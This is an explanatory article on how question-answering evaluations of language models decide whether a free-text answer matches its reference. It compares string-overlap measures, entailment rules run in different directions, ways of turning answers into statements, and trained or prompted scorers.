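# Judging generated answers by textual entailment: false accepts, false rejects and the measured reliability of language models

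## Why free-text answers need a test of meaning

Question answering is a standard way to measure how often a large language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) is wrong. An evaluator puts questions from a public dataset to the model and compares each reply, the generated answer, with the answer the dataset lists as correct, the reference answer. Widely used datasets include Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages). With thousands of questions and often several models, people rarely read every reply. Evaluators instead use an automatic procedure, the check, to decide whether each generated answer agrees with its reference answer. The published accuracy or error rate is a tally of the check's decisions.

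Multiple-choice answers are trivial to check, but free-text answers are harder because one question can have many right answers. Minjae Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, give the example of a question about the Tour de France with the reference answer "bicycle race". "Bike race" and "cycle race" are also correct, but a program that looks for the exact reference string rejects both. They call the resulting gap between true and measured correctness "metric misalignment". To address it, they compare meanings by checking whether the reference answer follows from the generated one.

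### Where matching words goes wrong

The two classic measures come from *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), where *p* is the share of the generated answer's words that also occur in the reference answer, and *r* is the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the generated one. A third measure, ROUGE-L, originally used to score summaries, works like F1 but counts only the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

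These measures suited SQuAD reasonably well because its answers are phrases copied from a passage. Even so, one person's answers scored only 77.0% on exact match against other people's. Most mismatches were trivial, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

Answers that models compose in their own sentences are far harder to grade. In one example from Minjae Lee and colleagues, the question is who plays Draco Malfoy, and the reference answer is "Thomas Andrew Felton plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies." The model, Alpaca-7B, correctly named Tom Felton. Suppose a second model had named Rupert Grint, who played a different character, in a sentence worded like the reference answer. The two answers score as follows.

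| Generated answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton. | Yes | Fail | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Rupert Grint plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies. | No | Fail | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Exact match marks both answers wrong. The overlap measures score the second answer higher than the first, so no pass mark can accept the first and reject the second. These measures give the name, the only part of the sentence that matters, no more weight than the word "movies".

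Real data contain the same failures. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) found that the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" had an F1 of 0.84 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP". They also found right answers with an F1 of zero, including "0.5–1.4 m" for "50–140 cm". They asked people to compare reference answers with answers that had failed exact match, and the raters considered 55% of the pairs equivalent.

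Exact match can greatly distort published scores, and it is not reliable even for ranking systems. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions and judged every distinct answer by hand, without knowing which system had produced it. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. An older system that copies its answers out of passages rose much less, from 45.9% to 58.8%. When its prompt included sample questions and answers, InstructGPT ranked second-lowest of the twelve by exact match and highest by human judgement.

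Overlap measures also penalise length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below a common ROUGE-L pass mark of 0.3, whether or not they were accurate. In the same study, people judged 200 answers from the model Mistral and found that only 40% of those ROUGE-L had marked as wrong were wrong. That figure may not be typical, because the researchers deliberately included answers on which ROUGE-L and a language-model grader disagreed.

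Comparing numerical representations of the words instead of the words themselves, as the measure BERTScore does, helps only a little. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, tested how often various measures give the more correct of two answers the higher score. Guessing would achieve 50%. ROUGE-L reached 55%, BERTScore 56% and their own measure, which uses entailment, 78%. They tuned that measure on a held-out part of the same dataset, and a language model wrote the candidate answers, so its lead may not be as large on other data. These limitations are less likely to explain why the similarity measures did poorly, since two sentences can be about the same thing, in nearly the same words, and still disagree.

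### Entailment and its three labels

Entailment is a relation between two texts. The first is the premise and the second is the hypothesis, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true given the premise. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether this relation holds. It normally uses three labels, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained to their annotators with a photo caption. Take "Two dogs are running through a field" as the premise:

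- Entailment: the hypothesis is definitely true. Example: "There are animals outdoors."
- Contradiction: the hypothesis is definitely false. Example: "The pets are sitting on a couch."
- Neutral: the hypothesis might be true. Example: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."

Entailment here is judged by ordinary understanding, not formal logic. Annotators used the caption together with what they knew about the world, so they could assume that dogs are animals and that fields are outdoors. This makes the relation usable on everyday text, but it also leaves room for disagreement, some of which carries over to any check that relies on entailment. When five people labelled the same pair, all five agreed in 58% of cases, and at least three agreed in 98%.

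An evaluator can judge a generated answer by treating it as the premise and the reference answer as the hypothesis. "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton" entails the reference answer for any reader who knows that Tom is short for Thomas and that Malfoy is a Harry Potter character. The sentence about Rupert Grint contradicts it. A reply that the actor is British is neutral because it doesn't identify the actor. Entailment has a direction ("this is a dog" entails "this is an animal", but not the reverse), so the choice of premise affects which answers pass.

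A test of meaning can handle differences of wording, but it can't make up for an incomplete list of reference answers. One question examined by Kamalloo and colleagues asks for a former name of Beijing. The dataset has "Peking", and a system answered "Jicheng", which is also right. Neither name implies the other, so comparing only the two texts gives no reason to accept the answer.

### What "hallucination" means in question answering

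In general use, a hallucination is a fluent statement that a model has made up. Minjae Lee and colleagues use the word for wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence. Evaluations of question answering usually use a cruder definition, in which a hallucination is any answer that the check has labelled wrong. The label doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and usually nobody has established that the model made anything up.

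Whether an answer counts as a hallucination therefore depends on the check used. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) reviewed how five 2024 papers proposing hallucination detection methods decided whether an answer was correct. Four used ROUGE-L, with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5, and the fifth asked GPT-4 whether the generated and expected answers meant the same. An answer that scores 0.4 is correct under one of these rules and a hallucination under another. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) uses a token F1 of 50 out of 100 as the threshold for SQuAD, and describes it as a proxy for that dataset, not a universal definition.

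Papers differ on whether a refusal counts as a hallucination. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) labels an answer as a hallucination whenever it does not contain the reference string. Under this rule, a model that replies "I don't know" has hallucinated, even though it has asserted nothing. *CHORD* (2026) first uses a grading model to sort answers into correct, hallucination and abstention, which separates open uncertainty from confident error. Comparing two published hallucination rates therefore requires knowing which convention each one follows.

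Valjakka and colleagues point out that some checks penalise any content the reference answer does not support, while others penalise only false content. A correct answer with an extra true detail therefore counts as a hallucination under the first standard but not the second.

### False accepts and false rejects

A check can label a wrong answer correct, which is a false accept, or label a correct answer wrong, which is a false reject. Both mistakes affect the published error rate, because it is calculated from the check's labels.

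*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows how much string matching can inflate a model's measured error rate. Two current models answered questions from three datasets, and human annotators judged 115 of the answers correct and 26 wrong, a true error rate of 18%. Exact match accepted none of the wrong answers but rejected 48 of the correct ones, which would have given a reported error rate of 52%. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference string, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones, which would have given a reported rate of 30%.

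Looser string rules still miss simple variations. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes a case where lexical matching failed to recognise a release date in a generated sentence because the sentence had "September 8, 2010" and the reference answer was "8 September 2010".

False rejects raise the reported error rate and false accepts lower it, so the two can cancel out. A check that makes twenty mistakes of each kind gives the correct error rate even though it mislabels forty answers. That may be enough for a reader of a leaderboard, but a researcher who uses the individual labels needs them to be correct, for instance when testing whether a hallucination detector can pick out the wrong answers.

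### From verifying extracted answers to judging generated ones

The idea of using entailment in question answering dates back to at least 2006, but early entailment systems were weak, and an attempt in 2013 worked poorly. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, returned to the idea with much better language models. They aimed to verify answers that systems had extracted from a passage, when no reference answer was available. One model rewrote the question and the proposed answer as a statement, the hypothesis. Another rewrote the sentence containing the answer so that it made sense on its own, as the premise. An entailment model then judged whether the premise entailed the hypothesis.

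One of their examples asks who plays the bad guy in the television series *The Good Place*. The system extracted the right answer, "Ted Danson", but the source sentence says only that Danson plays a character called Michael, not that Michael is the bad guy, and the entailment model rejected the answer. A verifier should reject it, since the passage does not support the claim, but in a check that measures accuracy this would be a false reject.

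SQuAD 2.0 is a version of the SQuAD dataset that includes questions the passage cannot answer. On it, an off-the-shelf entailment model rejected 78.5% of the answers proposed for unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the reference answers to answerable ones. But across five datasets, Chen and colleagues concluded that models trained only on standard entailment data were not effective verifiers by themselves.

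Using entailment to judge generated answers meant replacing the passage with the reference answer. Bulian and colleagues noted in 2022 that the method could be adapted this way, but they trained a dedicated matching model instead. In *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, Yao and Barbosa (2024) used GPT-3.5 to turn both answers into statements and then test whether one entailed the other. For a question about where the television series *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed, the only reference answer is "Oak Island". Exact match rejects a reply that adds that the island lies off Nova Scotia, even though that reply entails the reference answer. On ChatGPT's answers to Natural Questions, their check agreed with human judgements 88.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for lexical matching and 95.6% for a second person.

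In the same year, Minjae Lee and colleagues defined a generated answer as wrong if it does not entail the reference answer. In 2026, Yotkova and colleagues combined entailment scores from both directions to separate incomplete answers from equivalent ones.

Many evaluators now skip the explicit entailment step and ask a language model directly whether two answers match. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses such a grader because string rules handle variants like "FBI", "F.B.I." and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" badly, producing both false accepts and false rejects. The grader can also make both errors, since it still has to decide whether one text gives the answer contained in another.

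## Deciding what counts as correct and which way to test

An evaluator who compares answers by entailment has to choose a rule that turns the relation between the two texts into a verdict. There are four simple candidates:

- Forward: the generated answer entails the reference answer.
- Reverse: the reference answer entails the generated answer.
- Both: each answer entails the other, so the two mean the same.
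- Non-contradiction: the generated answer does not contradict the reference answer, so both could be true together.

The choice of test can change a published score by several points. Yao and Barbosa ran the forward and reverse tests, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, on about 15,000 answers that five systems gave to Natural Questions. By their counts, the systems' combined accuracy is 67% if an answer must pass both tests, 70% using only the forward test, 74% using only the reverse test, and 77% if passing either test is enough. They adopted the last rule. On TriviaQA, accuracy is 81% under the strictest rule and 88% under the most lenient.

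### What each rule accepts

Consider the question "Which city hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics?", with the reference answer "Barcelona hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics." The judge in this example knows some geography and knows that each Summer Olympics has one host city, but must take everything about the 1992 Games from the two texts. This restriction is necessary because, if the judge could also use the fact that Barcelona was the host, the reference answer would follow from any premise and every reply would pass the forward test.

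| Type of answer | Generated answer | True? | Forward | Reverse | Both | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The host of the 1992 Summer Olympics was Barcelona. | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| True extra detail | Barcelona hosted the Games, which opened in July. | Yes | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| False extra detail | Barcelona hosted the Games, which opened in May. | No | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
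| Vaguer | A Spanish city hosted the Games. | Yes | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Either A or B | Either Barcelona or Madrid hosted the Games. | Yes | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Self-contradictory | Barcelona hosted the Games, and no Spanish city did. | No | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Adding content to a premise never removes any of its consequences. If a reply entails that Barcelona hosted the Games, it still entails this after the model adds any other sentence, so the forward test passes an answer that names the right city and then gives the wrong month.

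The self-contradictory answer passes for a related reason. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, because no situation makes the contradiction true and the statement false. The answer in the table names Barcelona, but "Paris hosted the Games and Paris did not host them" also entails the reference answer. People don't judge ordinary text this way, and neither do classifiers trained on their labels, so it is hard to predict whether a real check would accept such an answer.

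The forward test rejects answers with missing content. "A Spanish city" does not entail Barcelona because it could also mean Madrid or Seville. "Either Barcelona or Madrid" also fails, because it would be true if Madrid had been the host.

The reverse test, in which the reference answer must entail the generated answer, penalizes additions but not omissions. The reference entails a compound statement only if it entails every part, so a single extra detail fails the answer, even if the detail is true. Making a passing answer vaguer never causes it to fail. "Some city hosted the Games" passes, though it tells the questioner nothing. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, call an answer trivial if someone could produce it from the question with the name blanked out. Their example is "Earth" as the place where Fiona Lewis was born.

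The two tests therefore guarantee different things. If the reference answer is true, anything that passes the reverse test is also true, but it may be useless. Anything that passes the forward test gives the right answer, unless it contradicts itself, but it may also include falsehoods. An answer that passes both tests is true and complete. However, only restatements of the reference answer pass both, and the table has just one.

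Non-contradiction is the most lenient of the four rules. If a consistent answer entails the reference answer, or the reference answer entails it, the two can be true together. So this rule accepts everything the others accept, apart from self-contradictions. It also accepts answers the others reject, such as "Barcelona is on the coast" and "I don't know".

Every rule gives the same verdict to the answer with the true extra detail and the answer with the false one. The reference answer does not include when the Games opened, so it has the same logical relation to July as to May. A rule that compares only the reference and the generated answer therefore cannot accept one and reject the other.

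### The true entailment set

Minjae Lee and colleagues adopt the forward rule and express it in terms of sets. Let *Y* be the set of all possible answer texts, written as full statements. For a reference answer *r*, the true entailment set is

*E*(*r*) = {*g* ∈ *Y* : *g* entails *r*},

which is the collection of all answers from which *r* follows. A generated answer is correct if it belongs to *E*(*r*) and wrong if it does not. Nobody can write this set out, because adding a sentence to any member produces another member. A check can only estimate it, and the estimated set consists of the answers that the check accepts. A false accept is then an answer in the estimated set but not in the true one, and a false reject is an answer in the true set but not in the estimated one.

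Under this definition, the reply that the Barcelona Games opened in May is correct, even though the month is wrong. Accepting it is therefore not an error, and an audit against human labels will not reveal the wrong month if the labelers followed the same rule. An evaluator who cares about such details needs a different definition, because a better classifier would also accept the answer.

Under this definition, the strictness of the test also depends on how the dataset words its reference answers. Entailment is transitive, so if *g* entails *r*, and *r* entails a vaguer statement *s*, then *g* entails *s*. Every member of *E*(*r*) therefore also belongs to *E*(*s*), so a more specific reference answer has a smaller entailment set. If a question asks only for the host city but the reference answer also includes the opening date, a reply that gives only the city would fail. Trimming the reference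 answer to what the question asks for fixes this without changing the check.

### A year in place of a date

Labels can easily depart from the forward rule, as an example from Minjae Lee and colleagues shows. The question is when the movie Benjamin Button came out, and the reference answer is December 25, 2008. Alpaca-7B gave only the year, 2008, and called the film "The Curious Journey of Benjamin Button" instead of *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*. The paper marks this answer as correct.

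The answer is wrong by the paper's definition, because a film released in 2008 could have come out in any month, so the year does not entail the date. If the reader also takes the title literally, the answer is about a different film, and neither statement entails the other. If the reader treats the title as a slip, the reference answer entails the generated one, so the generated answer passes the reverse test but still fails the forward test. The two statements can both be true on either reading, so the label fits the non-contradiction rule. The paper's automatic scorer is closer to that rule too, since it uses one minus the estimated probability of a contradiction.

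A single example can't show how many of the paper's labels have this problem. But vaguer answers are a common source of disagreement, and some published evaluations accept them while others reject them. In an example from Yao and Barbosa, the reference answer for where the body best absorbs iron is "in the duodenum". A human annotator accepted a system's answer of "the small intestine", which includes the duodenum. Yona and colleagues likewise count "1961" as a correct answer to when Barack Obama was born, although "August 4, 1961" is more informative.

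Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) take the stricter view in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. To check the quality of the data, they had another person answer 1,000 of the questions. When that person gave only the year for a question about a month and year, they counted the answer as an error. They also tried to prevent the problem by having each question state the level of detail required. Question writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of just "when", a rule the Benjamin Button question would have broken.

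Evaluators who can't rewrite their questions can instead score correctness and detail separately. Yona and colleagues give each question a list of reference answers, ordered from most specific to vaguest, such as "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". An answer is accurate if it matches any item on the list. Its informativeness is e^(−*λ*(*i* − 1)), where *i* is the position of the most specific item it matches and *λ* sets how quickly the score falls. With *λ* = 0.5, the three places score 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

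This scoring gives credit for partial knowledge that a forward test against a full date would miss. Asked several times when Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave three different dates, all in 1958, which was the correct year. A forward test rejects the invented dates, but it also rejects "1958", so a model gains nothing by giving only the year. Yona and colleagues tested a method that samples several answers and returns what they have in common. The method raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average when any item on the list counted as correct.

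### Unsupported claims and false claims

Valjakka and colleagues formally define their two standards for extra details. They treat an answer *a* as a collection of claims and compare each claim *c* with *R*, the reference answers for the question. In the definitions below, ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬ means "not".

- Reference faithfulness: *a* is a hallucination if it contains a claim *c* such that *R* ⊭ *c*.
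- Factual correctness: *a* is a hallucination if it contains a claim *c* such that *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or such that *c* is a specific, verifiable claim and is false.

Reference faithfulness amounts to the reverse test, whether the reference entails the answer, because the reference entails an answer exactly when it entails every claim in that answer. Factual correctness requires that the answer not contradict the reference and that its specific claims, such as names, dates and numbers, be true. The second requirement can't be checked from the two texts alone. For the paper, annotators applied this standard to 900 answers. They compared each answer with the reference first, and consulted Wikipedia or the web when the reference did not resolve a claim.

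The standards agree on most simple cases. If the reference answer is "Paris", then "Lyon" is a hallucination under both, and so is "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is wrong. They disagree about true extra details. The reply that the Barcelona Games opened in July is a hallucination only under reference faithfulness, while the reply that they opened in May is a hallucination under both. Factual correctness therefore distinguishes these two answers, which none of the four rules did, but applying it requires looking things up.

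How much the difference matters depends on how often models add true details and how often they add false ones. Yotkova and colleagues collected answers from three models to about 1,000 questions each, mostly on school and university subjects, and had people sort the answers into eight classes.

| Class of answer | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with true additions | 213 | 114 | 225 |
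| Right, with false or unsupported additions | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Partial | 37 | 251 | 73 |
| Right, but different from the reference | 235 | 102 | 242 |

True additions outnumbered false ones by at least 14 to 1. On answers like these, a strict reverse test would reject well over a hundred good answers per model to catch a handful of bad ones, and the forward test would wrongly accept only that handful. The ratio may be less favourable elsewhere, since longer answers give a model more chances to go wrong. Some false details may also have been missed, because only one person labelled each answer.

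The last row of the table covers answers like "Jicheng" for "Peking", which are right although neither answer entails the other. Of the four rules, only non-contradiction accepts them.

Feng and colleagues measured the gap between agreement with a reference and factual correctness more directly. They took answers already labeled for agreement with the references and asked annotators, who saw only the question and the answer, to look up the facts. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled "incorrect" were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled "correct" were not. On that evidence, a match with the reference is a fairly safe sign that an answer is right, but a mismatch is a much weaker sign that it is wrong.

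Neither standard measures accuracy. Valjakka and colleagues do not count "I am not sure" as a hallucination, nor a vague or incomplete answer unless it contradicts the reference or contains a false specific claim. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so this kind of rate needs to be reported with an accuracy figure. The grading instructions in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question answering on company documents, are explicit about this limit. They define soundness as one minus the share of assertions that are incorrect. Under these instructions, correct additions should not be penalised, and "I don't know" is not unsound but may be incomplete.

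### Whether one answer can replace another

Bulian and colleagues approach correctness from the point of view of the person who asked. In their definition, a generated answer is a good replacement for the reference answer if it meets two conditions, both of which depend on the question and on the passage that contains the answer:

1. It contains at least the same relevant information as the reference answer.
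2. It adds no misleading information and no excessive superfluous information.

The definition of a correct answer is asymmetric, like the forward test. For a question about why Warsaw has so many plant species, the reference answer is just "location". A system answered with a longer phrase describing the location, which counts as an improvement. If the longer phrase were the reference and "location" were the system's answer, relevant detail would be lost. In another case, the reference answer is "infrequent rain" and the system answered "rain", omitting the important word "infrequent".

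The first condition is a less strict version of the forward test, since an answer may leave out whatever the question makes redundant. For example, one question asks which types of teachers are retiring the most, and the reference answer is "secondary school teachers". "Secondary school" is also acceptable because the question already contains the word "teachers", but a forward test on the bare phrases would reject it. The second condition rules out the false addition that the forward test accepts, at least when the person judging can recognise it as false.

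To apply the definition, raters first judged whether the two answers were completely different. If not, they judged whether the generated answer would give the person asking at least the same information, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. If it would, the answers counted as equivalent. Otherwise, the raters recorded whether the generated answer left out important information, added misleading or superfluous information, or did both. Two raters who judged the same pair agreed 92% of the time, so people can apply the definition consistently even though words like "relevant" and "excessive" leave room for judgement. The direction of the comparison also matters in practice, since a matching model trained on these ratings agreed with the raters on 89.7% of test pairs, while a symmetrised version agreed on 84.6%.

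The raters could also read the passage that the answers came from, an advantage most evaluators of language models lack. A language model that answers from memory can add a middle name or a more precise date that no passage supports. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues found that their matching model generally accepted such answers, whether or not the added detail was correct. Their definition forbids misleading additions, but a check that uses only the question and the two answers often cannot detect them.

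### Matching the rule to the purpose

The forward rule is the best starting point for measuring accuracy on short factual questions. It requires the model to state the answer but doesn't penalize full sentences or added context. It works better combined with a test for contradictions, as in SimpleQA, which counts an answer as correct if it fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. An answer that contradicts the reference in any way is incorrect, even if the model hedges. An answer that neither fully contains the reference nor contradicts it is "not attempted", a category that includes refusals and, by the wording of the definitions, answers that are too vague.

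The test for contradictions rejects self-contradictory answers, and it can also reject answers that list several candidates to raise the chance that one is right. Wei and colleagues give the example of a question about which Dutch player scored from open play in a World Cup match. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst, and they mark "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" as incorrect. Taken literally, the statement that both men scored entails that Weghorst did, so it passes the forward test. It contradicts the reference only if the grader reads the reference as naming every player who scored, and an evaluator who wants that reading should state it in the instructions.

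The forward test already rejects "either A or B", so it needs no extra rule for such answers, but many language-model graders follow written instructions rather than a strict entailment test. The grading prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) therefore includes instructions to allow extra details and to reject an answer that offers several possibilities for the same thing without choosing one. The word "or" alone is not enough reason to reject an answer. In the study by Bulian and colleagues, one question was what acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, and the reference answer was "HIV/AIDS". Raters approved of a reply that added "or the use of immunosuppressive medication", since it names a second cause without expressing doubt about the first.

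Requiring entailment in both directions suits questions that ask for a complete list, where an extra item is as much a mistake as a missing one. The grading prompt in *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a test for AI research agents, uses a similar approach for questions with a set of answers. The grader checks whether each expected item is present, then lists any items that are not in the reference. Because missing and extra items are recorded separately, the evaluator can decide how heavily to count each. Requiring entailment in both directions works poorly for conversational replies, because most of them say more than a short reference answer does.

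The reverse rule belongs in tasks where the model's output should contain nothing that its source does not support, such as summarising a document or answering from retrieved passages. Valjakka and colleagues accept faithfulness as the proper standard for such tasks. The source in these tasks is long enough to support a full answer, whereas a reference answer of two or three words supports almost nothing beyond itself. Even giving the reverse direction more weight affects how answers are scored. Yotkova and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two directions, with a weight of 0.85 on the reverse one. They rank a right answer with true additions above a partial answer, but their measure scored the two in that order in only 16% of comparisons.

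Non-contradiction is useful for counting false statements if the evaluator separately reports how often the model gave a usable answer. It also suits questions for which the reference is only one of many acceptable answers. But it overstates accuracy because it gives full credit to evasive replies.

Some graders replace the single verdict with a scale. Feng and colleagues' grader gives full marks to an answer that is equivalent to the reference, or more specific and consistent with it. If the evidence it retrieves is inconclusive, a coarser answer scores 0.85 and a partial one 0.6. An answer that offers several candidates scores 0.25. A false statement about what the question asks cuts the score by three quarters, but a wrong opening month would not trigger that penalty on a question about the host city. The numbers are a matter of judgement, but the evaluator has to decide in advance how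 to score a vague answer, and a reader who disagrees can change the numbers and recalculate the result.

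## Building the check: statements, scorer and threshold

Once evaluators have chosen a rule, they need a program to apply it to thousands of answers. The program has to rewrite the answers as statements, so that one can entail another, then score each pair and turn each score into a verdict.

### Turning answers into statements

Entailment holds between statements, but a short answer is often only a fragment of one. "1969" is neither true nor false on its own, so it entails nothing. Combined with the question "When did people first land on the Moon?", it becomes "People first landed on the Moon in 1969", which entails that they first landed in the 1960s and contradicts the claim that they first landed in 1970. The reference answer needs this conversion, and so does the generated answer unless the model replied in a full sentence.

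*Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Demszky, Guu and Liang, 2018) describes two converters, originally built to produce training data for entailment models. The first uses grammatical rules. A parser identifies the parts of the question, and the program removes the question word, restores the word order of a statement and inserts the answer. Even to combine a simple question like "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" with "Trader Joe's", the program must attach "where" to "go", not "buy", and add the preposition "to".

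The second converter is a neural network trained on about 100,000 examples that people wrote or corrected. These people saw the question and answer but not the source passage, so that they would not add facts from it. The same precaution makes sense when a language model does the conversion, because a model that sees the reference answer may correct a wrong answer while rewriting it.

The two converters make different mistakes. The rules produced "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", where the network correctly wrote "on". But the network changed the verb in a question about when Johnson crashed into the wall, writing that he "shot into the wall halfway through the race". The network's output matched a human-written statement word for word in 44% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 30% to 54% for the rules. These figures understate the quality, because most statements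 can be worded in several ways. Raters gave human statements an average of 4.8 out of 5 for completeness, and scored both converters' statements only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower.

Chen and colleagues trained a larger model, T5-3B, on the same examples. It copes better with unusual word order, but they describe two ways it fails:

- The answer is of the wrong type. For "How old is the vice president of the United States?" and the answer "Mike Pence", the converter wrote "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States." That was true at the time, but it doesn't give anyone's age.
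- The answer disappears. A long question described how Theodore Roosevelt formed the Progressive Party and then asked what else people called the party. The converter copied the description and left out the answer.

The second failure is more dangerous when both texts go through the converter. If it drops the answer from each, the two statements are identical and any reply passes. Searching the converted statement for the answer's words would catch this, but not the Mike Pence error. Both problems seem rare. Chen and colleagues examined 300 errors made by their verifier and traced only seven to question conversion.

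Minjae Lee and colleagues prompted the models to answer in full sentences, so they had to convert only the reference answers into statements. One result was "The movie Benjamin Button come out December 25, 2008", where the verb keeps the form it had after "did" in the question, but an error like this doesn't change the meaning.

Even a full sentence can depend on the question for its meaning. A classifier can't compare "It came out in 2008" with another statement until "It" is replaced with the film's name. Chen and colleagues had this problem with their source passages. Their system correctly answered that Sun Tzu wrote *The Art of War*, but the rewritten source sentence still called the book "The work", and the entailment model rejected the answer.

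### Choosing a scorer

An entailment classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and assigns a probability to each of three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction). Minjae Lee and colleagues use a ready-made classifier called DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge-mnli. The "mnli" refers to MultiNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs from many kinds of text. *TRUE* (2022), which compares methods for checking factual consistency, uses the much larger T5-11B, trained for 25,000 steps on ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult pairs.

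The weakness of these classifiers is their training data, which consists of general sentence pairs rather than questions and answers. Chen and colleagues got better results by adding converted examples from Natural Questions.

A prompted language model can take the question, the reference answer and the generated answer as input together, so it doesn't need the conversion step. The prompt sets the rule for accepting an answer. One published prompt accepts an answer only if it is "semantically equivalent" to the reference, which is closer to entailment in both directions than to the forward test. The prompt's wording also affects how often graders make mistakes.

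Language-model graders usually return only a verdict, but an evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can also get a score. *TrueTeacher* (2023), a paper on checking summaries, uses the probability that the model will generate "Yes" as the score.

The prompt should always include the reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that comparing an answer with a reference is easier than judging whether it is right without one. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,000 human-labelled answers, half of them correct, to problems in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. The language model Qwen3-32B labelled 96% of the answers correctly with the reference answer and 79% without it.

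Small models can do the job if the comparison is easy or if they have been trained to compare answers. *Answer Matching* reports a Scott's π of 0.97 for a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Scott's π measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. On VerifyBench, however, the general-purpose Qwen3-1.7B labelled only 81% of answers correctly. xVerify-0.5B, which is less than a third of its size but was trained to compare answers, reached 82.5%, and the 3-billion-parameter version of *CompassVerifier* (2025) reached 90%.

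Yan and colleagues also built a harder set, on which the largest CompassVerifier scored 88% and Qwen3-32B scored 72%. This comparison is unfair to Qwen3-32B because they selected answers on which five language models, including Qwen3-32B, had split three to two.

### A small trained matcher: BERT-as-a-Judge

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how to train a small matcher. The matcher is a 210-million-parameter encoder, a model that classifies text instead of writing it. It takes the question, the generated answer and the reference answer, and returns the probability that the generated answer is correct.

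They collected answers from 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks, which consisted of multiple-choice questions, questions about a supplied passage, and mathematics problems. A large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, labelled the answers. They then trained the encoder on about a million of the labelled triplets from seven of the tasks, which took about 20 GPU hours.

To test the machine labels, 11 people made 3,212 judgements of their own and agreed with Nemotron 97.5% of the time. A third of the 80 disagreements concerned answers that could reasonably be judged either way. Human reading errors accounted for 19% of the disagreements and machine reading errors for 17%.

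The researchers then compared the encoder with other scorers, using Nemotron's labels as the standard. One was a regex check, which uses a text pattern to find whatever follows "Final answer:". It then compares that text with the reference by exact match, ROUGE-L or a mathematics program, depending on the task. The table gives the average percentage of answers labelled correctly.

| Scorer | Multiple choice | Questions about a passage | Mathematics |
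|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 89 | 73 | 87 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, prompted | 55 | 69 | 73 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on the same data | 93 | 89 | 91 |
| Gemma-3 12B, prompted | 97 | 88 | 94 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 98 | 84 | 95 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 98 | 89 | 94 |

The encoder matches graders about 60 times its size. But it was trained on Nemotron's labels and also scored against them, so reproducing Nemotron's mistakes raises its score. People disagreed with Nemotron on about 3% of the answers about passages, which is far too little to explain the encoder's 16-point lead over regex but enough to erase its one-point lead over Gemma.

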